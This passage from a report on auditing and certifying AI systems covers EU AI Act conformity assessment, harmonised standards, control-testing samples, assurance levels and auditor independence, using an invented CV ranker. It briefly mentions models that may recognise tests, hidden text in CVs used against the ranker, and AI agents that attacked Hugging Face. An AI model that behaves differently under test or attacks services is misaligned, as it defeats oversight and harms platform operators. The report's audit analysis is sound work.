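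Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and the declaration for ten years after placing the system on the market. If the company first sells the assessed ranker on 2 December 2027, it must be able to produce them until December 2037. Member states have to make arrangements for providers that go bankrupt before then. The minimum for logs of individual rankings is only six months, so in 2030 the company could still have its test report on the ranker but no record of how it ranked a particular applicant in 2028. If applicants can bring discrimination claims after six months, the company should keep the logs longer, as far as data protection law allows.

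Here is the whole sequence for the invented ranker:

| Step | Who acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check the quality management system | Head of compliance | Signed report with any faults and corrections |
| Check the technical documentation | Head of compliance | A conclusion for each requirement in Articles 8 to 15 |
| Compare the documentation with actual practice | Head of compliance | List of differences, all resolved before release |
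| Sign the declaration | Managing director | EU declaration of conformity |
| Add the CE marking | Product manager | Digital marking on the login page |
| Register | Legal department | Public entry in the EU database |
| Store the records | Legal department | Complete file until at least December 2037 |

A substantial modification after release would start the assessment again.

### What a notified body does

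If the invented company sold face recognition and had not applied the standards, it would have to follow the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It would apply to a notified body of its choice and declare that it had not made the same application to another one. This prevents a company from applying to several bodies at once and using the most lenient one, but it doesn't clearly prevent it from trying a second body after the first has refused.

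The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and then the technical documentation. Where its work requires it, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, including remote access. If the documentation leaves questions open, the body can ask for more evidence or tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

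Suppose the company reports that its face recognition wrongly matched 2 of 10,000 people, and the notified body finds that only 60 of them were over 70. It could ask the company to test 2,000 more people in that age group. If the company then used studio photographs, although customers will use cameras in railway stations, the body would have good reason to run its own test with station cameras. The Act does not specify how large that test should be.

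A notified body can get access to the model itself only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity, shown that they were insufficient, and made a reasoned request. This protects trade secrets, but the body may spend much of its time studying documents and outputs as a result. An assessor might want to look inside the model earlier, for example if it suspects that the model can recognise tests.

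The notified body issues a certificate if the system meets the requirements; otherwise it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data fall short, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Retraining could cost far more than the assessment, so a provider should ask about its data first.

Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for listed uses, and the notified body can extend it. The body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem. Providers can appeal. While the certificate is valid, the body periodically audits the quality management system and may visit the development site or retest the system. The provider must tell the body about planned changes that could affect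 compliance.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The European Union's amendment gives the Commission's AI Office responsibility for some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body and can take it back if the body performs badly.

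### Whether there are enough notified bodies

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) explains in *Notification* that a national authority must verify that an assessment body meets the law's requirements, then notify the Commission and the other member states. The Commission lists these bodies in NANDO, a public database. Providers should check it before planning a release, because the list changes and a body listed under another law may not be able to assess AI.

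The bodies' permitted scope is more useful to know than their number. Under the amendment, each designation has codes that show what the body may assess. One group of codes covers AI in particular types of regulated product, another covers biometric systems, and a third covers the underlying technology. If ten bodies had codes for medical devices and none had a code for face recognition, a face-recognition company would have nobody to assess its product.

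A shortage of notified bodies seems likely, at least at first. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned that too few organisations would be available to review AI devices and that this could hinder the Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but they had also been through a similar change when the EU rewrote its medical-device law. The amendment is meant to ease the shortage by letting a body make a single application under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for one.

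### Presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that meets the AI Act in another way has to explain why its method is good enough. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a provider follows a cited standard, the presumption of conformity means that the authorities would have to prove that the provider does not comply.

The presumption of conformity applies only if the provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited, so an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide it. Holding a certificate isn't enough if the provider doesn't follow the standard in practice. The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and an assessor should read that annex first.

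The first standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision in the Official Journal made it applicable on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it mainly to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Its 13 parts include procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reports and the assignment of responsibilities.

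EN 18286 leaves the requirements for the AI system itself, in Articles 9 to 15, to other standards. The invented company could use it to show that it has a procedure for testing accuracy, that trained staff follow the procedure and that someone reviews the results, but not that 90% agreement is accurate enough. The standard covers only one of the many articles that apply to a provider, although CEN-CENELEC claimed in its announcement that it "changes everything".

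Read literally, the Act might not give a standard on quality management any presumption of conformity with Article 17. Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and the European Commission referred to Articles 9 to 15 when it asked for the standards, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission cited the quality management standard anyway, and the July amendment mentions a presumption for both sections, so authorities will probably accept it. A careful provider would still keep evidence for each part of Article 17 and not rely only on the standard's name.

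### The standards that are still drafts

The other standards, including those for all the subjects in the table below, were still in development in October 2026. A provider can use the drafts as a guide, but they create no presumption of conformity and may change.

| Subject | Article | Draft | What the invented company must justify by itself for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Why the remaining risks are acceptable |
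| Data and bias | 10 | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Why 60,000 old applications represent today's applicants |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Why its logs are detailed enough to reconstruct a ranking |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Why 90% agreement is appropriate |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Why its protection against hidden text in CVs is adequate |

The amendment confirms that a high-risk system can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This applies only to products that fall under that law, and only if their declaration of conformity covers the same points.

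*Making digital regulation work*, a study based on interviews with 23 AI providers, estimated that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement one technical standard. The invented company would have less than six months to implement any standard that appears after early June 2027. The study's forecast that most of the standards would appear by early 2026 was already too optimistic. The study also reported about 35 standards under consideration, far more than a small company could study in a year.

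The company shouldn't wait for the final standard, since it can adopt EN 18286 now and organise its tests around the drafts. Wherever it departs from them, it can write a page explaining what it did and why. Annex IV requires such a description anyway when no harmonised standard applies. If the final standard requires a larger test set, the company will need more CVs but can keep most of its procedure.

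### Should providers assess themselves?

The Act's introduction supports self-assessment by providers, at least in an initial phase. It says that existing certifiers have experience of product safety, while AI in areas such as hiring poses different kinds of risk. An expert in pressure valves, for example, may not know how to judge whether a shortlist of job applicants is fair. Requiring notified bodies for every listed use could also delay good products while the bodies assess bad ones. The provider knows its system best and has access to all the data and code, whereas a notified body has to justify its need for access to the model. A provider that breaks its duties also faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

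Critics answer that a company has an interest in passing its own product. The EU's data protection authorities argued in 2021 that high-risk systems should generally undergo third-party assessment before sale. A person notices when a toy breaks, but a rejected job applicant doesn't know that the ranking system put her 40th, or that it would have put a man with the same career 12th. Few complaints would therefore reach the authorities, and without complaints they may never ask for the file. New York City requires an independent auditor for the same kind of tool, though only for a much narrower calculation.

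Outside assessment can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years, although a notified body had approved its quality system. A notified body under Annex VII also starts from the provider's own documents and tests. But it can demand another 2,000 test cases and refuse the certificate, which the invented company's head of compliance may find hard to do a week before the launch.

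Self-assessment looks defensible as a temporary arrangement, mostly because there are too few qualified assessors. It seems weakest for systems like the ranker, where the people harmed can't see the harm. How well it works will depend on whether authorities examine files without waiting for complaints. There is no enforcement record to judge by yet because the requirements don't yet apply.

Self-assessment also gives more weight to the standards, because a provider that assesses itself will mostly do what they require. The dispute is therefore partly about who writes them. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on lobbying, complained about the Commission over the Act's standards. The group is concerned about how transparent and inclusive the process of adopting them is.

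The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring, credit and the other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A lack of capacity could keep the present arrangement in place for a long time, since few organisations will train experts to assess hiring software while nobody is required to use their services.

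## Auditing whether controls work, and certifying management systems

The invented company's test results apply to one version of its CV ranker. The company may release hundreds of updates within a year, and no outsider can retest them all. An auditor can instead check the controls meant to ensure that the company tests every version itself.

Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* illustrates the difference with a fictional lender whose software scores loan applicants. To test the controls, an auditor checks whether the lender has a fairness policy and whether its developers followed it. To test the software, the auditor compares approval rates for different groups of applicants. Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on the other. A company with careful procedures can sell unfair software if it chose a poor criterion for fairness, and a careless company can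 release good software by luck. GAO (2026), the financial audit manual of the US Government Accountability Office, similarly states that finding no errors in accounts is not evidence that the controls work.

### Design and operation

A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the right authority carry it out as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if such people do carry it out as prescribed. Both definitions come from PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the American standard for auditing controls over listed companies' financial reports.

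Suppose the invented company has the control "no release without a signed test report." This rule doesn't require the ranker to have passed the test, or the report to be about the version going on sale. It also lets anyone sign, including a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. The company could follow the rule every time and still release a ranker that had failed, so the auditor should examine the control's design before collecting signed reports as evidence. A better rule would require the head of compliance, before each release, to sign a report showing that the exact version being released passed every test in the plan.

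A walkthrough is often the best way to find such gaps. The auditor follows one release from the developer's first change to the customer's login page, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each step the auditor asks what would happen if something went wrong, such as a test failing on a Friday evening while a customer was waiting for the update.

### Four ways to gather evidence

The PCAOB lists four methods in order of how much evidence they usually produce, from least to most:

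| Method | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the release manager how releases work | People may describe the rule instead of what they do |
| Observation | Watches the team release an update | People are more careful when somebody is watching |
| Inspection | Compares signed reports with the release log | A signature doesn't prove that anyone read the report |
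| Re-performance | Repeats the check, for example by running the test again on the same version | It takes time and needs access to the system |

Under the PCAOB's standard, inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. A release manager might say, "We never release anything without a signed report." She may not know that engineers on night duty can send out a fix without her, or she may want to protect her colleagues.

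Her answer is weak evidence because a manager at a company that breaks the rule would probably give it too. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the company always follows the rule and that it breaks the rule in one release out of ten. If 95% of managers at companies that always follow the rule would give this answer, and 80% of managers at companies that sometimes break it, her answer raises the probability that the company always follows the rule from 50% to only 54%. Finding a proper report for each of 25 random releases would raise that probability from 50% to about 93%, because a company that breaks the rule one time in ten would pass that check only 7% of the time.

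Inquiry still helps auditors decide where to look. Asking "Who can release an update when you're on holiday?" may reveal a second way to release updates that the written procedure doesn't mention.

If software enforces the rule, the auditor can use a copy of the system to try to release an unsigned version and see whether the software blocks it. A program normally treats the same situation the same way each time, so a few attempts may be enough. But the auditor also has to check who can change the program or switch it off.

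### How many releases to check

Suppose the invented company made 600 releases last year, most of them small updates, and that people enforce the rule. The auditor first defines a deviation, a case where somebody did not follow the control. Here, that is a release whose report is missing, covers another version, or was signed by the wrong person or after the release.

The auditor then needs a complete list of releases, which should come from the servers that deliver the software. If the auditor instead picked 25 items from the folder of test reports, the sample could never include a release without a report.

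A sample with no failures only puts an upper limit on the true failure rate, as in a test of the ranker itself. If 25 randomly chosen releases show no deviation, the limit at 95% confidence is about 11%, or roughly 66 of the 600 releases. If 60 show none, the limit falls to about 5%.

| Releases checked | Deviations found | Highest likely deviation rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
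| 25 | 1 | 18% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |

These figures assume a large number of releases. For 600 releases, they are slightly too high. If the company had made only 30, the auditor should check them all.

GAO's manual accepts smaller samples. Under it, auditors can conclude with 90% confidence that a control fails at most 5% of the time if they find no deviations in 45 items, one in 78 or two in 105. The manual uses this confidence level because auditors usually have other evidence about the same controls. An auditor of an AI company may have less of that evidence, which is a reason to prefer the larger samples.

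One deviation doesn't necessarily mean that a control is ineffective. The PCAOB notes that no control gives absolute assurance, so an effective one can have occasional lapses. But if the auditor planned to check 60 releases to show that at most 5% of all releases deviate from the control, a single deviation means the sample no longer supports that conclusion. For controls over legal compliance, GAO tells auditors to conclude that the control is ineffective if deviations exceed the planned number, and then to find out whether the lapse broke the law.

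The auditor should also find the cause. If a new employee forgot to get a signature, the problem may be limited to that person's releases. If engineers used an emergency route that skips the signature, every emergency release probably has the same fault, and the auditor should examine all of them.

GAO considers it generally inappropriate to check a few more releases after finding a deviation, in the hope that they are clean, unless the auditor planned for it. For example, a control that fails 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing a check of 45 items with no deviations allowed. If the auditor checks another 33 items after finding a single deviation, and accepts the control if those are clean, the chance of passing rises to 14%.

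If the company can't find a report and the auditor has no other way to check the release, GAO counts that release as a deviation. Otherwise a company could improve its result by losing the worst files. The auditor may replace a sampled release only if the control didn't apply to it, for example because the company cancelled the release.

Even 60 proper signatures don't show that the tests were any good. The auditor could pick five of the 60 releases, rerun the accuracy test on each and compare the results with the reports. It also helps to spread the sample over the year and change the tests each year, so that staff can't prepare for them.

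### Control tests at each stage

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply these methods to companies that develop the most capable models. An internal audit function checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports to its board. The paper proposes sample tests for each stage of a system's life. The last column below adapts some of them to the invented ranker:

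| Stage | Test proposed for frontier companies | Equivalent for the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Find occasions when the safety framework stopped or materially changed a development or deployment decision | Find a release that the company delayed because of a failed test |
| Data | Trace worrying outputs back to their source in the training data, and check the filters | Trace a biased ranking back to the old applications behind it |
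| Development | Verify that the deployed model is the same version that evaluators tested for safety | Compare the digital fingerprints of the tested and released files |
| Evaluation before release | Check that fixes address the cause of a weakness, not just the prompts that exposed it | Try new ways of hiding text in a CV after the company has blocked white text |
| Monitoring | Check that incidents led to changes in the model, controls or policies | Pick ten complaints and look for what the company changed |

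The governance test is the most revealing, because a framework that has never affected a decision may exist only on paper. But a company may have had no reason to stop a release, so the auditor should look at the releases that came closest to being stopped and ask why each went ahead. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking board minutes for deployments that proceeded despite unresolved safety concerns. They offer all these tests as illustrations and don't report trying them at a company. The list ends with monitoring, so it has no test for retirement. An auditor of the ranker could choose 20 former customers and search the backups for applicants' data that the company should have deleted.

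Gomez and colleagues recommend combining audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they are expensive and their findings go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but can miss technical failures. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet attackers exploited a known vulnerability that it had left unpatched.

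Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas. According to the paper, they are a reasonable baseline, but findings about AI may be out of date months before the next audit. After an incident, a company could add a quick review of six to eight weeks, though this would give less assurance than a full audit. Automated checks can run all the time, but somebody has to audit them. More auditing also takes more of the safety staff's time.

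### A prototype for outside assurance

Kim and colleagues designed a procedure for outside assessors that covers both how an organisation built a system and the results. The assessor first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected members of the public. A table of responsibilities shows whom to ask about each stage, and an interview guide supplies the questions. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documentation.

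The assessor then grades many aspects of the system as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". Each aspect gets one grade for process and another for outcome. For example, a team might have studied carefully how its tool would fit into existing work (a good process) and still have produced a tool that disrupts that work (a poor outcome). The report ends with one of four overall conclusions:

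1. The assessor didn't have enough access to judge the system.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

Making inadequate access a separate result is sensible, because a company then can't get a better conclusion by withholding its records.

Two of the researchers tried the procedure on real systems. They interviewed four people about a large private firm's tool for labelling business documents, and seven about a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. The document tool had already failed. Leaders had pushed for it because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible, and the team had not properly consulted its intended users. In the housing project, a user wanted to know what effect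 the system had on people but had no way to find out.

An accuracy test would have missed these useful findings. But the researchers collected no data, performance records or documentation in either trial. They relied on what the PCAOB ranks as the weakest kind of evidence, and they did not test the half of the procedure that deals with outcomes. Faults are also easier to find in a project that has already failed.

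The researchers also interviewed six experts, who saw a ten-minute presentation of the procedure. Most found it sound and thought professionals could use it, but some worried that assessors would reach different judgments about the same system. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and want longer studies that compare teams with and without the procedure.

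### Limited and reasonable assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how thorough the audit was. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information, provides two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk the auditor accepts of giving a clean conclusion on a materially wrong statement.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. The invented company's auditor might write, "In our opinion, the release control operated effectively throughout the year." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and would write something closer to "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the release control did not operate effectively." An auditor who had checked only a few releases could give the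 limited assurance conclusion but not the reasonable assurance opinion.

Reasonable assurance is a higher level than limited assurance, although the word "reasonable" may suggest otherwise. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) equates reasonable assurance with the level of a financial audit, and limited assurance with the level of a financial review, which is less thorough. The definitions don't give a percentage for either level.

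A report should state both the subject of its conclusion and the level of assurance, because the two are separate. Compact's article oversimplifies by associating reasonable assurance with direct tests of an AI system, and limited assurance with reviews of controls and documents. A thorough test of 60 releases could support reasonable assurance that the release control works, while a quick test of the ranker on 50 CVs would support very little assurance.

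Auditors' access also limits the level of assurance they can give. According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors who can't interview staff or see incident records can judge only the design of a control. If auditors can't get the technical information they need, they should offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who can't obtain even limited assurance may have to decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

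Many auditors will need outside specialists to judge an AI system. IAASB (2026) has amended several standards, including ISAE 3000, to cover the use of external experts. The changes apply to assurance engagements of this kind that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Software companies often give business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report includes security, and the company chooses whether to add the others.

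A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is much more useful to a customer because it also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any deviations.

A SOC 2 report on the invented company could show that only authorised staff can open applicants' CVs, but it wouldn't normally show whether the ranker treats women fairly. SOC 2's processing integrity criteria concern whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time, and a ranker could do all of that with a biased formula. The report may also exclude suppliers, such as the company whose language model reads the CVs, so an employer should check what it covers.

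Frontier developers also publish SOC 2 reports and security certificates. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered these companies' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and covers areas including policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, monitoring and improvement. A company seeking certification hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) doesn't certify companies itself.

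In stage 1, the auditors read the documentation and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit. They might find that the invented company has no procedure for assessing how its ranker affects applicants. In stage 2, they interview staff and inspect records to see whether the company follows its procedures and whether the procedures work. The company must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate, but a plan to correct a minor one may be enough.

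The certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is shorter than the initial audit and covers only part of the management system. It then does a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

The standard includes a list of controls, and the company selects those that fit its risks. It records its choices and reasons in a "statement of applicability". This flexibility makes sense because an employer that only buys AI has little use for controls on training data. But two certified companies can have quite different controls, so a customer who sees only the certificate doesn't know which ones the auditors examined.

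A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. Certification bodies can operate without accreditation, so a customer should look for the accreditation body's mark and confirm that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for these certifiers. According to ISO/IEC (2025), it adds requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it as their criteria. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, says the rules cover auditors' skills, independence, confidentiality and the audit process. One person rarely has all the necessary skills, which include AI, law, ethics and auditing. ICAEW warns against treating ISO/IEC 42006 as a standard for AI audits in general,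 because it applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001.

### What a certificate shows about one system

An accredited certificate is evidence that the invented company had a working management system for AI when the auditors visited, but it is only weak evidence about the ranker. Suppose the company has 12 AI systems and the auditors choose three at random and look closely at their records. There is a 75% chance that the ranker is not among them. If it is, the auditors will mainly check whether the company assessed the risks, ran its tests and acted on the results, and they don't have to test the ranker themselves.

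*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides for the certification company BSI, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as assurance about an organisation, whereas the European standard EN 18286 concerns a defined set of AI systems. The slides list nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches the AI Act's duties to report serious incidents and communicate with authorities. BSI benefits if customers think they need both standards, but Compact's article also concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 can't by itself provide the assurance that the AI Act requires.

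Defenders of certification can reply that a good test result for version 4.2 of a system is weak evidence about version 4.3, while a working management system makes it more likely that somebody will test version 4.3 and respond if it fails. The certifier also comes back every year. Certification can also save work, because 200 customers can rely on one audit instead of each sending a questionnaire. Sam De Silva, a lawyer quoted by ICAEW who sits on the BSI committee for AI standards, expects ISO/IEC 42006 to give boards, regulators and the public confidence that auditors have examined management systems consistently and in depth.

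This is a good argument for certifying organisations, but it depends on the certifier testing whether controls operate, not just whether the documents exist. ICAEW's article gives no evidence that certified companies' systems fail less often. An employer considering the ranker should therefore ask for the statement of applicability, the test report on the version it will use, and the certificate's scope, which may cover only one office or product.

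## Choosing an auditor: independence, competence and access

An employer that receives a certificate and test report for the hypothetical CV ranker still has to judge whoever produced them. An auditor needs enough independence to report a fault, enough skill to recognise it and enough access to find it. These needs often conflict because the people who know a system best usually built it.

### Who audits AI systems

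| Auditor | Who pays | Usual access | Reports to | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | The company, from the project's budget | Everything | Product manager | Faults in its own assumptions, or that would delay the launch |
| Independent validation unit | The company, from a separate budget | Code, data, developers | Head of risk | How staff and customers really use the system |
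| Internal audit | The company | All records and staff | The board | Technical faults behind well-kept procedures |
| Accountancy or testing firm | Usually the audited company | Whatever the contract allows | The client, sometimes also the public | Technical faults (accountants) or weak management (testers) |
| Specialist evaluator of advanced models | The developer, donors or a government | Queries, sometimes much more, for a few weeks | The developer, often also the public | Everyday harms outside its specialism |
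| Regulator | Taxpayers, or fees from the industry | Whatever the law lets it demand | Government and courts | Faults that nobody has complained about |
| Researchers and journalists | Universities, donors or readers | The public product and public records | The public | Causes inside the company |

Suppose the ranker's file reader loses the second page of some CVs, and the company's testing policy exempts updates to the file reader. The developers may never look for the fault. Internal auditors could confirm that everyone followed the policy and still miss the fault. A testing firm would find the lost pages if its contract covered uploaded files, but might not learn about the exemption. A journalist who collected stories from 50 rejected applicants could notice the pattern without being able to explain it. ProPublica studied COMPAS this way, comparing the tool's scores with defendants' later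 records without seeing the formula.

### Independent challenge inside a bank

Banks have long paid some of their staff to criticise the models that other staff build. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, made "effective challenge" a guiding principle in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

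For example, a validator might suspect that a loan model underestimates how many restaurants will default. She has the right incentives if her bonus doesn't depend on how much the bank lends. She has the competence if she can build a rival model and compare the two. She has influence if she can keep the bank from using the model until someone addresses her concern. Otherwise, even a good report might change nothing.

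The Federal Reserve and OCC also explained why a model's users can't replace the auditor. A lending manager will complain when the model rejects good customers, but has little reason to object when it approves bad ones and his sales rise. Users also focus on what affects their own results, and may believe a model is safe because it has been profitable so far. Similarly, recruiters who use the ranker meet the people it recommends but rarely hear about the others.

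The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026 replaced the 2011 guidance. It keeps effective challenge but puts less weight on separating validators from developers. It still mentions conflicts of interest between the two groups, but states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is partly right, because a separate department can approve everything it receives. But an outsider can find out in minutes whom a validator reports to, while judging her rigour means repeating some of her work.

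The definition of model risk has also narrowed. In 2011 it covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation, but it now covers only financial ones. A company that applied the new definition to hiring might rate an unfair CV ranker as low-risk, because rejected applicants seldom cost it money.

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. When the OCC announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), it said the regulators would soon ask for information about how banks use these systems. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "super intelligence", its new name for AI. The framework lists internal audit and independent challenge as sources of assurance, and suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more scrutiny than a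 sophisticated model that drafts internal documents.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the OCC's framework creates no requirements for banks. The framework also lets the independence of assurance work vary with how fast a system changes and how far the bank relies on a supplier. That flexibility is risky because a model that a supplier updates every week seems to need an independent check more than a stable model does.

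### What makes an outside auditor independent

Most outside auditors depend for their income on the companies they audit. If a company pays an auditor €60,000 a year and can replace it at any time, a critical report could cost the auditor €300,000 over five years.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that removed this pressure in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers divided 473 factories into two groups at random. For one group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several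 things at once, the result doesn't show how much the change in payment mattered on its own.

A company can also pay an auditor in computing credits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR therefore relied on the company it was investigating for an expensive and important tool, though this doesn't make its findings wrong.

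Advisory work creates a second source of pressure. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of listed American companies from selling many kinds of advice to the same clients. An AI auditor would have a conflict of interest if it helped the invented company write its test plan and then judged whether the plan was adequate. Explaining a fault it has found would not create this conflict, as long as someone else designs the repair.

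A client can also get a favourable report by controlling the scope. If the contract covers only German CVs, an honest auditor could give a clean conclusion on a ranker that misreads Spanish ones. If the client can keep reports secret, it can hire several auditors and publish the most favourable report. The contract should let the auditor extend the work after finding something suspicious, and publish at least the scope, the conclusion and a list of anything the client refused to show. The client may reasonably correct factual errors and ask for time to fix a security fault before publication, but it shouldn't be able to approve the conclusion.

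The contract also affects who bears the losses from a careless audit. An auditor might limit its liability to the fee, and a rejected applicant, who has no contract with the auditor, may be unable to claim anything. But if liability were unlimited, insurers might refuse to cover small firms, leaving the work to a few large ones.

Under an early draft of California's SB 813, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This presumption would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. It does not appear in CalMatters' summary of the enacted law.

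### What carries over from financial auditing

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that the assurance profession already has most of the structure it needs. Assurance works as well for a claim such as "the ranker agrees with recruiters at least 90% of the time" as for a statement about profits. The existing standard, ISAE 3000, separates five roles: being responsible for the system, measuring it, commissioning the audit, giving the opinion and relying on that opinion. Related standards cover auditors' ethics and the quality of their firms' work.

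ISAE 3000 also distinguishes attestation engagements, in which somebody else measures the system and the auditor checks the result, from direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. For the ranker, an attestation auditor might check how the company chose its 1,000 test CVs and rerun part of the test, whereas a direct auditor would collect new CVs and assemble a new panel of recruiters. The direct engagement costs more, but the company can't influence the results by choosing easy CVs.

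Brown founded BABL AI, which sells AI audits and campaigned for the European Commission to use ISAE 3000 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires independent audits of the largest platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Brown considers this a success for the framework but reports a serious weakness. Accountancy firms could check whether a platform had a risk process and followed it, but they struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved. There were hardly any criteria for this, so each firm wrote its own.

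An accountant can check a company's accounts against established rules, but most AI auditors have to develop criteria for each job and show that they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same ranking system without either making a mistake. Auditors also have no settled rules on how large a sample to take or how much variation between runs is acceptable.

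Concern for reputation may not be enough to keep AI auditors honest. Arthur Andersen had an excellent reputation to lose when it approved Enron's accounts, and it collapsed after investors had already lost their money. Some campaigners expect reputation to keep AI auditors honest, as it is supposed to do for accountants. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points to Andersen's collapse as an example, but the case is at least as strong as evidence for the opposite view.

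Competence is hard to judge from outside because few people are trained in both assurance and AI. Professional bodies now offer certificates in AI auditing and governance, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a code of conduct. A certificate shows that its holder completed a course or passed an exam, but the invented company would learn more from reading one of the auditor's earlier reports, with the client's name removed, and from meeting the people who would do the work.

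The company could also test candidates by planting five faults in a copy of the ranker, such as a file reader that drops pages and a training set that contains 50 of the test CVs, and giving each candidate two days to find them. It should include at least one fault in the records as well as in the software. A candidate who finds four faults is probably more useful than one who finds one and writes a polished report about it.

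### What each level of access allows

In the table below, each row adds to the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A conclusion it could support | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | Submit CVs and read the recommendations | "Changing the first name moved 3% of these applicants" | Why it happened, or whether customers use the same version |
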